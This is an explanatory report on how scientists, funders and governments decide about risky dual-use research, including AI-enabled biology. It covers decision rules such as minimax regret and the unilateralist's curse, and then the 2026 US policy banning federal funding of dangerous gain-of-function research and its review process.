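Governments have long used a looser idea, the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the version from the 1992 Rio conference on the environment. Under that version, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. But the principle gives little guidance on how much to spend or on which threats.

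Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, proposed a version of the precautionary principle for the largest threats, under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Another is that politicians have a motive to delay, because the burdens of a precaution fall on today's voters and its benefits may come long after the next election. A third is that under uncertainty, unlike risk, the probabilities are unknown, and unknown probabilities are not necessarily small.

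The difficulty is that an imaginative person can connect almost any research to a catastrophe. Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat helps, but it reintroduces the dispute about which threats are realistic. The better reply is that precautions should be proportionate to the risk. In *When Intent Isn’t Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that greater risks justify stronger oversight, coordination or constraint. He warns that too much precaution lets fear constrain research, while too little makes institutions complicit in avoidable harm. On this reading, the principle gives officials a reason to spend more on a possible catastrophe than on a nuisance that is certain to occur, and to begin with precautions that sacrifice little. Sunstein has become more tentative, and the 2024 essay describes its closing paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision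 theorists.

### Minimising regret

In decision theory, regret is the difference between the loss from a choice and the smallest loss any available choice would have produced, given the true state of the world. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret.

If the invented tool is hazardous, withholding it is best, with a loss of 5. Managed access then has a regret of 15 and open release a regret of 95. If the tool is harmless, open release is best, with no loss, so managed access has a regret of 5 and withholding a regret of 18. Minimax regret therefore favours managed access, because its largest regret is 15, compared with 18 for withholding and 95 for open release, whereas maximin favoured withholding.

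The rule suits decisions about dual-use science because it counts both a missed medicine and an attack as mistakes. But adding an option that nobody would take can change the decision between two others. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, closing down the whole line of research, with a loss of 0 if such tools are hazardous and 60 if they are harmless. That option has a regret of 60, so the rule excludes it. But it lowers the best available loss in the hazardous case from 5 to 0, which raises the regret of managed access from 15 to 20. The largest regret of withholding is still 18, so withholding becomes the recommended choice.

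A decision-maker can limit the list to actions that somebody would actually carry out, then check whether the answer changes when options are added or removed. If it does, as it does here, the choice was close and the rule cannot settle it alone.

### Testing a choice against many assumptions

All these calculations take the losses as given, but people may dispute the losses as strongly as the probability. They may disagree about how many people the worst misuse would kill, how many would die because drug discovery slowed, and whether an official should weigh a death from an attack the same as a death from an untreated disease.

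Robust decision making is a method for choosing policies when experts disagree about the probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed it in the early 2000s for problems such as climate policy and water supply. Analysts calculate how a proposed policy would perform under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the combinations in which it does badly, change the policy to cope with them, and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably well across most plausible combinations, even if it is the best in few of them.

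A very small version is possible with the invented tool.

| Assumption | Managed access has the lowest expected loss if the chance of hazard is | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Original losses | 6% to 46% | Managed access |
| Vetting is easy to evade: managed access loses 40 if the tool is hazardous | 8% to 27% | Withholding |
| Vetting is slow: managed access loses 15 if the tool is harmless | 15.8% to 16.7% | Managed access |
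| Misuse is ten times as bad: losses if hazardous are 1,000, 200 and 50 | 0.6% to 8% | Withholding |

Managed access is a sound compromise only if the vetting works and does not delay too many legitimate users. If vetting is slow, the range of agreement almost disappears, and the biologist and the security official disagree again. If misuse is ten times as bad, withholding is clearly the better choice at both the official's estimate of 40 per cent and the biologist's 10 per cent. The developer might therefore learn more from a trial of the vetting system than from another survey about the probability of hazard.

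The method's weakness is that analysts can test only the assumptions they think of. An analysis in early 2025 could easily have left out the possibility that an AI model would write a working viral genome. Supporters reply that critics can add their own assumptions and rerun the analysis, which is easier than persuading everyone to accept one forecast. They also use the results to find weak points in a policy, and leave the final trade-off to the people responsible for it.

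### When a mistake cannot be undone

A developer can open up a restricted model later but cannot take back an open release. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) draws on the theory of financial options, where investors pay for the right to make a choice later. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

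In the invented example, suppose the chance of hazard is 5 per cent. Open release then has an expected loss of 5, slightly better than the 5.75 for permanent managed access. Now suppose that one year of managed access will reveal for certain whether the tool is hazardous, and that the loss over that year is a fifth of the table's figure for permanent managed access, which is 4 if the tool is hazardous and 1 if it is harmless. The developer will then release the tool if it is harmless, with no further loss, or withhold it if it is hazardous, with a further loss of 5. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.4, far less than the 5 for immediate open release. With the option to wait, immediate open release is the best choice only if the chance of hazard is below about 1 per cent, rather than about 6 per cent.

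This result depends entirely on learning something during the year. If no test takes place, or if a rival releases a similar tool in the meantime, the developer gains little by waiting. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm if patients die while a restriction delays their treatment. Sunstein notes that US guidance on regulation has suggested deferring a decision to collect more data but has also warned that delay has costs. Officials often can't calculate those costs without the same missing information that justifies the delay.

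An interim decision deals with part of this problem. It is a binding choice made before the risk is settled, and it is reopened on a set date or after a specified event. It should also name the evidence people expect to have by then and who will pay to collect it, since a delay without a research plan only postpones the argument.

### When many groups can act alone

The example so far has had one developer, but in practice several laboratories or companies may have the same result, and any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many harmful releases even when everyone means well. Each group estimates for itself whether release would do good, some estimates are too optimistic, and the most optimistic group determines what happens.

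If each of n independent groups has probability p of wrongly judging a release safe, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10 per cent, the chance of a release is 41 per cent with 5 groups and 88 per cent with 20.

Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include the hydrogen bomb. Only four governments are thought to have known its mechanism until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy was keeping the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call the publication a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake in 1859 when he imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, which many other people could have done but had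 not.

The formula assumes that the groups make independent errors. But developers read the same papers and run the same benchmarks, so they will often be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where they all make the same mistake or none does, the chance of a release stays at 10 per cent however many groups there are. The true figure usually lies between 10 per cent and the formula's result. Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement among the groups less reassuring.

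A group can correct for the curse without consulting the others. The winner of an auction is likely to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth, so sensible bidders lower their offers to allow for this. Bostrom and colleagues calculate a similar correction for releases, using a model in which both the true values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 1. If only one group is able to act, it should go ahead whenever it estimates the release's value to be above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. Few real decisions come with such numbers, but a laboratory can ask whether it would still publish if it learned that every other laboratory with the same result had decided against it.

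This advice would have discouraged some people whom many now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act alone and says that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, perhaps because societies were then too deferential. They suspect that deference has weakened in science, where prizes go to whoever is first. The case for restraint is also stronger for an open model release than for most acts of dissent, because the release, unlike a decision to hold back, cannot be reversed.

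### Who should decide for everyone?

If groups agree to decide together, they need a decision rule, and each rule makes some mistakes more likely. The table shows the results for five independent reviewers, each of whom misjudges 10 per cent of hazardous tools and 10 per cent of harmless ones. The results for a designated body are based on the same error rates as for one reviewer.

| Rule | Chance of releasing a hazardous tool | Chance of blocking a harmless one |
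|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must approve (majority) | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five must approve (supermajority) | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve (single veto) | 0.001% | 41% |
| One designated body decides | 10% | 10% |

Bostrom and colleagues point out that letting any single reviewer veto a project creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic reviewer decides and harmless work is blocked far too often. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have such a veto and have repeatedly used it to stop resolutions that the others wanted. A veto also lets a reviewer with a private motive, such as a competing project, stop a rival.

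Majority voting does well because the middle opinion decides the result, however extreme the others are. It does less well when reviewers are often wrong. If each were wrong 30 per cent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Experienced reviewers disagreed widely in the study by Greene and colleagues, which suggests that an error rate of 10 per cent may be optimistic. A majority can also outvote the only member who understands a particular virus. Reviewers who share a mistaken assumption will make the same error under any of these rules, so a panel gains more from adding people with different training than from adding people with the same training.

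A supermajority is useful when one mistake is much worse than the other. On the figures in the table, if a tool is as likely to be hazardous as harmless, requiring four votes to release it is better than requiring three only when a wrongful release is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful block. The default outcome when a vote falls short matters just as much, so a rule that doesn't specify it is incomplete. Requiring four of five members to approve a release protects against dangerous publication, while requiring four of five to block one protects against censorship. Advisory boards have voted on contested papers, sometimes reversing themselves within months.

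Deferring to one body makes it clear who is responsible. Almost any single decision-maker would remove the unilateralist's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would work. A body with trained staff, access to confidential information and a record of earlier cases should decide much better than that person would. The danger is bias, because nobody can outvote a regulator that is too close to industry, or one that is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for cures. A national body also has no authority abroad. If each country defers to its own regulator, the country with the most favourable view of the research decides for the world.

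Any vote also requires deciding who can vote. Limiting it to groups that could carry out the release favours approval, because groups that thought the work too dangerous may never have developed the ability. Millions of people who can't do the work may still bear the risk, and they have a claim to be heard. Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result, since such a voter would influence the others without giving up anything.

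### How much can scientists leave to others?

Perhaps scientists need not think about the risk of misuse if a funder, a regulator or a review board judges it. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Thomas Douglas (2014) uses the term "scientific isolationism" for the general view that researchers may make scientific decisions without assessing how people will use the results. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

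We do not accept this attitude from other toolmakers. Most people think an arms manufacturer should consider what a customer will do with the weapons, and a chemical supplier should consider whether its cleaning products will end up in illegal drugs. According to Douglas, uncertainty is no excuse. A government selling weapons to rebels in a civil war cannot predict how the rebels will use them over the long term, but it must still try.

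A better defence of isolationism is the division of moral labour, in which people take on different moral duties so that the whole system works well. A defence lawyer, for example, argues for the client and leaves it to the court to be fair to everybody. Similarly, researchers could concentrate on the science while a specialist agency assesses misuse. This would avoid duplicated work, put people with the right expertise in charge and let the agency assess whole types of research at once.

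Douglas finds two problems with this defence. The arrangement excuses scientists only if the agency does its job, and in 2014 most funders and ethics committees did not consider misuse. Even with a good agency, freeing scientists from the duty completely would be unwise. In the rare cases where the risk is clear and severe, a quick assessment takes little effort and may prevent a disaster. Douglas concludes that scientists may usually leave the judgement to others, but not when the risk is clear and severe.

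Some researchers say their restraint would make no difference because someone else would soon make the same discovery. Douglas replies that a delay of months or years can allow time to prepare new rules or defences. Researchers may also have a reason not to join a group that is doing wrong, even if each person's contribution is small.

Reviewers have taken on more of this work since 2014, but not for most purely computational projects. The phage team decided what to leave out of its training data without official guidance, which is the kind of judgement Douglas says remains with scientists. Williams-Jones reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument, that no single actor can see how others will use knowledge once it moves into a new setting, so everyone involved has to ask who could notice a risk and whether those people have the means to act on it.

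### Agreeing on what to do, but not on why

People can accept the same measure for different reasons. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, an idea he developed in the 1990s to explain how judges with opposing philosophies can agree on a verdict. Similarly, one person may want to protect a forest because it stores carbon and another because God made it, and both can vote to make it a park.

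A biosafety officer and a security official can both support controls on who may handle dangerous biological materials without agreeing on how likely an attack is, because the controls serve both biosafety and biosecurity. Managed access to an AI model could attract support from an even more varied group. People who fear misuse would like the vetting, those who doubt the danger may want the usage records to prove their point, and a company's lawyers may want evidence that it took reasonable care.

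These agreements can collapse when circumstances change. After a year without an incident, the sceptic will say that the records show the tool is harmless and that the restrictions should end. The person who fears a rare catastrophe will say, correctly, that one quiet year is poor evidence about an event that might happen once in a century. The two sides agreed on the measure but never discussed what would end it. A partial solution is to negotiate the review date and the conditions for lifting the measure at the start, while everyone still wants the agreement.

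Members of a coalition can each openly state their own reason for supporting a restriction, even when those reasons are incompatible. This responds to the principled objection that the public deserves a reason and that a coalition with five incompatible reasons cannot give one. People burdened by the restriction can then challenge each reason separately, and if one turns out to be false, the measure may still have enough support from the others. The arrangement becomes objectionable when officials announce a shared justification that hardly anyone involved believes.

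### Why keep looking for consensus?

Reducing disagreement is still worthwhile when a decision doesn't require consensus, because every method described here works better when the disagreement is smaller. A narrower range of estimates is more likely to fall entirely on one side of a break-even point. If groups share their data, one of them is less likely to be far too optimistic, although Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing can itself be the dangerous act when the data are an information hazard.

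Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI has no established process for forming a scientific consensus on policy, and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should create one. He takes the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. IPCC authors meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement through argument rather than by voting. When they fail, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical likelihoods and publish the dissenting comments.

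Bommasani argues that disagreement among AI researchers does not rule this out, because climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first. People with opposed views can still agree on better ways to measure AI systems, and they can agree on a procedure before they agree on an answer. The *International AI Safety Report* found broad support for judging open models by their marginal risk (the danger they add to what already exists), although experts still disagree about how large that risk is. Even a failure to agree can be informative, because if no biosecurity test has general support, researchers know what to work on and governments know not to base a rule on any one test score.

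The IPCC model would need some changes to suit AI-enabled biology. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years, while the phage preprint made part of the National Academies' assessment out of date within months. A conference of AI researchers would also need many more people who have worked with viruses, since much of the dispute is about laboratory work.

Critics of the IPCC also complain, as Bommasani acknowledges, that authors who are trying to agree tend to concentrate on expected outcomes they can support with numbers, and so omit or play down extreme ones. Experts on AI disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus report could be weakest on the subject that most concerns biosecurity officials. Publishing the full spread of estimates alongside the agreed text would help. A developer facing the losses in the invented example could choose managed access with some confidence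 if every credible estimate lay between 10 and 40 per cent. But if the report gave only an agreed figure of 25 per cent, the developer could not tell whether a quarter of the experts had said 70.

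## How do funders and institutions decide whether a risky project may go ahead?

A funder can stop a project before it starts by declining to pay for it. A university can stop it a little later by denying the scientists use of its laboratories. In the United States, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now governs both decisions whenever federal money is involved. The White House dated the policy 20 July and released it on 28 July. It forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and requires independent review of projects that might turn into it. The policy relies on scientists to judge which category, if either, their own project falls into.

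### From a list of pathogens to a list of outcomes

Earlier federal rules applied mainly to named pathogens. The 2012 policy called for special review only if a project used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and might produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. A 2014 policy gave research institutions a formal part in the review, and guidance in 2017 added a process for work that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. In 2024 the Biden administration combined and widened these rules. UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, which carries a report from the journal *Science*, notes that more studies would have needed special review under the 2024 rules, though these were narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

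Wolinetz (2024), a former official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, told a Senate committee that the older system was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. She added that each policy had taken years of consultation.

The White House abandoned the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect. President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 that day, giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The replacement was due in early September 2025 but came more than ten months late. In the meantime, nobody could be sure whether the rules from 2012 to 2017 still applied.

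The new policy has no list of pathogens. UCLA (2026) advises its researchers that it applies to every biological agent used in life sciences research. What matters is whether the work could lead to one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism
- disrupting immunity to the agent or weakening a vaccine against it
- making the agent resistant to a useful treatment or preventive measure, or harder to detect
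- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

These are almost the same seven effects that the 2012 policy used, but they now apply to any agent, and research that meets the definition loses federal funding altogether instead of receiving closer review as it did before.

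Research with one of these outcomes meets the definition only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and lost agricultural trade. The AI-designed phage project described earlier would probably fall outside the definition, because a virus that attacks only *E. coli* is most unlikely to cause such a surge. Without this second condition, the project might be covered. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes microorganisms that can kill any living organism, which presumably covers a virus that kills bacteria, and a strict reader might treat the phages' success against resistant bacteria as a change in what the agent can infect.

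Dropping the list allows the rules to cover a newly generated genome, but scientists can no longer check a list in a minute and get the same answer as a colleague. The study by Greene and colleagues suggests that judgements about consequences are much less consistent.

### How likely is likely enough?

The policy sorts projects with potentially serious consequences by what relevant experts would expect to happen. It does not require anyone to give a numerical probability.

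| Likelihood of a listed outcome | What follows |
|---|---|
| Technically possible, but experts would think it highly unlikely | No special federal review |
| Experts would generally expect it with "non-trivial likelihood" | Potential DGOF research: independent review before any funding |
| The researchers seek or achieve it, or there is a "substantial risk" of it | DGOF research: no federal funding |

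The policy allows for disagreement by requiring review if experts in the field would generally see a real chance that a project will lead to a listed outcome, even if they are far from certain. No single expert's alarm or scepticism is enough to trigger or prevent a review.

The policy does not define "non-trivial" or "substantial" numerically, although the difference between them can decide whether a project is reviewed or banned. ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, calls the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous. The wording also ignores how bad the outcome would be. Someone comparing expected losses would accept a one per cent chance of a minor crop disease more readily than a one per cent chance of a pandemic, but the policy applies the same phrase to both. A reviewer who regards one per cent as "highly unlikely" could therefore allow the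 project that risks a pandemic.

It is also unclear whether a large enough benefit takes a project out of the banned category or whether reviewers should consider benefits only for projects that were never in it. The ban has no exception for valuable research, and the policy's opening section describes the banned work as a category in which the benefits do not outweigh the risks. However, the policy directs reviewers in a footnote to weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm, and it exempts the development of essential medical products.

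### One project, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to predict how a respiratory virus will evolve so that vaccine makers can prepare. It plans to train an AI-enabled biological tool on the genomes of past strains and on data about how well antibodies recognised them. It will then make some of the predicted variants in a weakened laboratory strain and test whether antibodies from vaccinated people still work against them. The team applies for a federal grant to cover both the modelling and the laboratory work.

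A project that only trained the model would not need this kind of review. But the policy applies if a proposal also includes plans to create or modify a biological agent based on computational work, and that laboratory work would meet the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research.

Before applying, the lead scientist must attest in writing whether the project meets either definition. This is difficult because nobody yet knows what the model will propose. The team does not want to make the virus more dangerous, but it wants to find variants that antibodies fail to recognise. Making one could disrupt immunity, the second outcome on the list. If the strain were fully virulent, the team would arguably be seeking a banned result. Because the strain is weakened, serious consequences are much less likely, so the lead scientist declares the project potential DGOF research.

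The university's institutional review entity then helps the lead scientist write an initial analysis of risks and benefits, which must be ready before the application goes in. The entity needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflicts of interest. The policy also encourages universities to add people from the local community. Under the previous rules, for example, UNT Health in Texas used its existing biosafety committee as the entity but left out the community members, according to its *Institutional Review Entity Charter*. A second official, the institutional contact for DGOF research, certifies that the application is accurate.

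None of the five members is required to know machine learning. The hardest question in this project may be how much the model's proposals could differ from natural variants, and five virologists might not be able to answer it.

The funding agency checks the attestation as well as the science, and may identify a danger the university missed. If it is considering funding the project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan must change the experiments to ensure that no DGOF research takes place. The team might offer to test isolated surface proteins instead of whole viruses, keep the model's output on a secure computer, and tell journal editors about the work before submitting a paper.

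So the review is mainly a search for a version of the project that falls outside the banned category. The drafting is careless, because one passage allows potential DGOF research after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan excludes plans for carrying out DGOF or potential DGOF research. Under a literal reading, such a plan could never permit the research it is meant to make acceptable. The drafters presumably meant that the changes should remove the danger, and the agencies will need to clarify this in their guidance.

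The application then goes to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are to come from more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. AI is not listed, though the body can add other fields. Intelligence agencies will also be able to contribute information. The body should give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable".

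A faster route takes 30 days at most. Agency heads can request it if a project's benefits exceed its risks and the work is either critical to national security or a direct response to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The team would probably qualify only once the virus was causing an emergency, months after vaccine makers would have wanted the answer.

The body makes a recommendation, but the agency decides. The policy doesn't specify how the body should vote, and leaves its procedures to a charter that the body will write itself. It also sets no default outcome if 90 days pass without a recommendation. These details can matter as much as the members' expertise, as the comparison of voting rules in the previous section showed. The policy doesn't expressly forbid an agency to fund a project after a negative recommendation, but the body must report publicly on its recommendations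 each year, so an agency that did this might have to defend the decision.

Suppose the body recommends starting with isolated proteins and using the weakened virus only for variants that look safe. The agency agrees and makes this a condition of the grant. The university's review entity then checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan.

Six months later, one variant grows much better than expected. If the work may now meet the definition of DGOF research, the lead scientist must stop it immediately and notify the university's institutional contact, the review entity and the agency within 24 hours. This requirement is one of the policy's better features, because it applies to results that no panel could have foreseen. But the penalties cover failure to "recognize" unanticipated DGOF research as well as failure to report it, so a scientist who misread an ambiguous result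 in good faith could also be penalized.

For violations, the government may withdraw current funding immediately and bar the scientist or the university from federal life sciences money for up to five years. Each grant agreement will also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who obtained money by knowingly making a false claim.

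The project would have avoided the independent body if the lead scientist had attested that it was not even potential DGOF research. To catch mistakes and lies, the body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but the policy sets no minimum. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of applications a year, so a small panel is unlikely to audit anywhere near a quarter of them. If it audited 2 per cent, a false attestation would have a 98 per cent chance of escaping an audit. Audits that concentrated on work with dangerous agents or on AI-generated designs would probably find more errors than a random sample of the same size.

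### Computational work on its own

The team could also have split the project into two grants, one to train the model and another, a year later, to test its predictions. The first grant would then have needed no independent review, and the policy would not have stopped the team from releasing the model publicly before anyone had considered the second grant.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves an entity of concern. This exception covers research in countries the government has designated as a concern, and research elsewhere outside the United States by designated institutions or people. Eligibility for federal money therefore depends on where a model is built and by whom, not on what it can do. A fairly harmless model built in a country of concern is ineligible, even though a much more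 capable one built entirely in the United States is eligible without any review of its capabilities.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing laboratory work and exempting computation. A design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, and most of the phage designs failed at that stage. A rule that covered all biological software would also affect many ordinary studies, since most genetic research now uses bioinformatics.

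The argument is strongest when the same team does both parts, and much weaker when a team in one country releases a model and a stranger in another uses it, because no American funder will see the stranger's laboratory plans. Under the policy, an information hazard can count as a serious consequence, but only for research "with a biological agent", so a dangerous file does not meet the definition if nobody has worked with an agent.

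For now, the US government has chosen to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to do this. The policy gives the group no power to restrict anything and no reporting deadline. The science office must review the whole policy at least every four years, taking account of new technology. Four years is a long time in this field, although nothing prevents an earlier revision.

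A university could, on its own initiative, ask its review entity to examine any model trained on data about dangerous pathogens before release, regardless of who funded it. The entity would need some members who understand such models, and the review would add a few weeks to a small number of projects.

### Deadlines and suspended projects

The new system can't work until the government has built it, and the policy set deadlines for doing so.

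| What the policy requires | Deadline, counted from 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent review body | 18 October 2026 |
| Guidance from funding agencies | 17 November 2026 |
| Lists of entities of concern | 17 November 2026 |
| Review entities at research institutions | 16 January 2027 |

These dates are uncertain. One section of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, but another gives them 180, which would move the guidance deadline to January. A *Science* report, carried in Chinese by 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), puts the deadline for the review body at 26 October, apparently counting from the day of release.

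By early December 2026 there was no clear public sign that the review body, the guidance or the lists had appeared. The agencies may have made progress without announcing it, and the policy requires them to publish the lists only "as appropriate". Institutions have until mid-January to set up their own review entities and train their staff, but they have not seen the guidance they are supposed to follow. They are also unsure which of them need a review entity. CITI Program, which provides research compliance training, points out that one part of the policy requires a review entity only where research has DGOF potential, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding.

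Delay does the most harm to scientists whose work has already stopped. In June 2025, under the executive order, NIH ended its support for DGOF projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended others. According to 虎嗅网, 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 were still on hold when the new policy came out, and about half of them involved tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but scientists do not usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous epidemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects didn't use pathogens directly and instead studied antibodies against deadly viruses. NIH later paused at least several more projects.

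Some of the tuberculosis projects may be on the list because the definition includes making an agent resistant to treatment. Microbiologists often select for resistant bacteria to learn how a drug fails, and this work could produce a listed outcome without a realistic chance of an epidemic. A careful panel would probably clear many of these studies quickly, perhaps with a few conditions, but no such panel existed when NIH suspended them.

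NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, states that the suspension will end once agencies issue their guidance and set up the review mechanisms. Agencies can then process the paused projects under the new rules. The suspension therefore meets the definition of an interim decision, because a specified event reopens it. But the government controls when that event occurs, and no date ends the suspension if the government is late. Some of these projects had been idle for about 17 months by December 2026. In that time, a laboratory can lose its trained staff, and a patient study may lose its participants. A simple remedy would have been to require NIH to review each suspended project itself if the new body did not exist by a fixed date.

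### Critics and defenders

Some critics of the policy, including Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, have spent years asking for stricter controls. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch thinks the government could implement the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is intended to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. As 虎嗅网 reports, Gronvall also objects that researchers often cannot predict the result of an experiment, which is why they run it.

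ASM supports strong oversight but fears that broad definitions and high penalties will stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards holding other countries to American standards (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Within the United States, though, he would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training than risk prohibiting research on detecting, preventing and treating disease.

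The chilling effect is plausible because a cautious scientist can avoid the policy's burdens and risks by studying something else. Declaring a project potential DGOF research means more paperwork and a wait of about three months, and failing to declare it could end a career. Agencies will have no record of proposals that scientists decide not to write, but the government could look for the effect by comparing the number of applications in affected fields, such as drug resistance in tuberculosis, before and after July 2026. A fall would not prove that the policy was responsible, especially when other research budgets were changing, but a steady number would be good evidence against the strongest criticism.

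NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* calls the policy a "paradigm shift" and stresses that it contains the first explicit federal prohibition on DGOF research. ASPR, the government's preparedness agency, takes a softer line in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which says the policy should not impede basic or applied research and will streamline oversight. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has argued that funding agencies will no longer be able to assess their own work.

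Bhattacharya has a point. Under the earlier arrangements, agencies such as NIH decided which of the experiments they funded deserved tougher scrutiny (Reason, 2025). An agency that has championed a research programme for years is poorly placed to notice that it has become dangerous. A single panel should also be more consistent than many separate ones. But the funding agencies will establish the new body and keep the final decision on each grant. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. The choice of members will largely determine how independent the body is.

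The critics and defenders may both be right about different parts of the system. The independent body addresses a real conflict of interest, but the definitions are vague, and the agencies could make them clearer with worked examples. Twenty short project descriptions, each with a decision and the reason for it, would help a tuberculosis researcher more than another definition of "substantial". The agencies could base these examples on the suspended projects.

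### Private money and other systems

The ban covers only federal funds. A university that receives federal life sciences money must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research among its privately funded projects and report it to its main federal funder each year, but the policy does not forbid the work. The policy encourages, but does not require, companies and institutes with no federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that failure to do so may affect their chances of federal money later. The U.S. Government acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation and has asked a working group to explore the options. This gap matters especially for AI-enabled science because many of the companies that build the models do not need research grants.

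Private funders can screen proposals voluntarily, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that also works on biological threats, has produced a screening guide for them. Voluntary screening requires no new law, and a foundation can choose to include computational projects. However, it doesn't stop an applicant from finding a less careful funder, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

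NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a separate draft biosafety policy that would cover some privately funded work. The policy would replace guidelines, dating back nearly 50 years, that cover research with genetically engineered or synthetic DNA and RNA. The draft would cover laboratory research that involves natural pathogens, toxins or most genetically modified organisms and poses a known or potential risk to human health. It would apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. It would also remove some requirements for low-risk work. NIH accepted comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

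The draft deals more with accidents than with misuse, but the two systems would overlap. In the invented project, the university's biosafety committee would check the containment of the weakened virus while its review entity considered whether the research was DGOF. According to a summary by NIH (2026), the draft would require institutions to report any incident in a high-containment laboratory and any escape that might put the community at risk. Each institution would also give NIH a written assurance of compliance, which would need NIH's approval and last four years. Incident reports could eventually provide a record of how often particular kinds of work go wrong, which the debate badly lacks. The draft covers only laboratory settings, so it would not apply to the training and release of a model.

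A bill in Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would go further in separating reviewers from funders. Federal agencies would need approval from a new Life Sciences Research Security Board before funding high-risk research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* includes the bill among Congress's options for independent review or a ban. The bill's text, from the Office of Rep. Morgan Griffith, lists types of research that would count as high-risk and lets the Board add new ones by majority vote. The Board could therefore respond to a new AI capability much faster than a four-year policy review could. But a small group would also have considerable power to widen its own authority, and if it were wrong, its binding decisions would be harder to correct than recommendations. The Board would control only federal funding.

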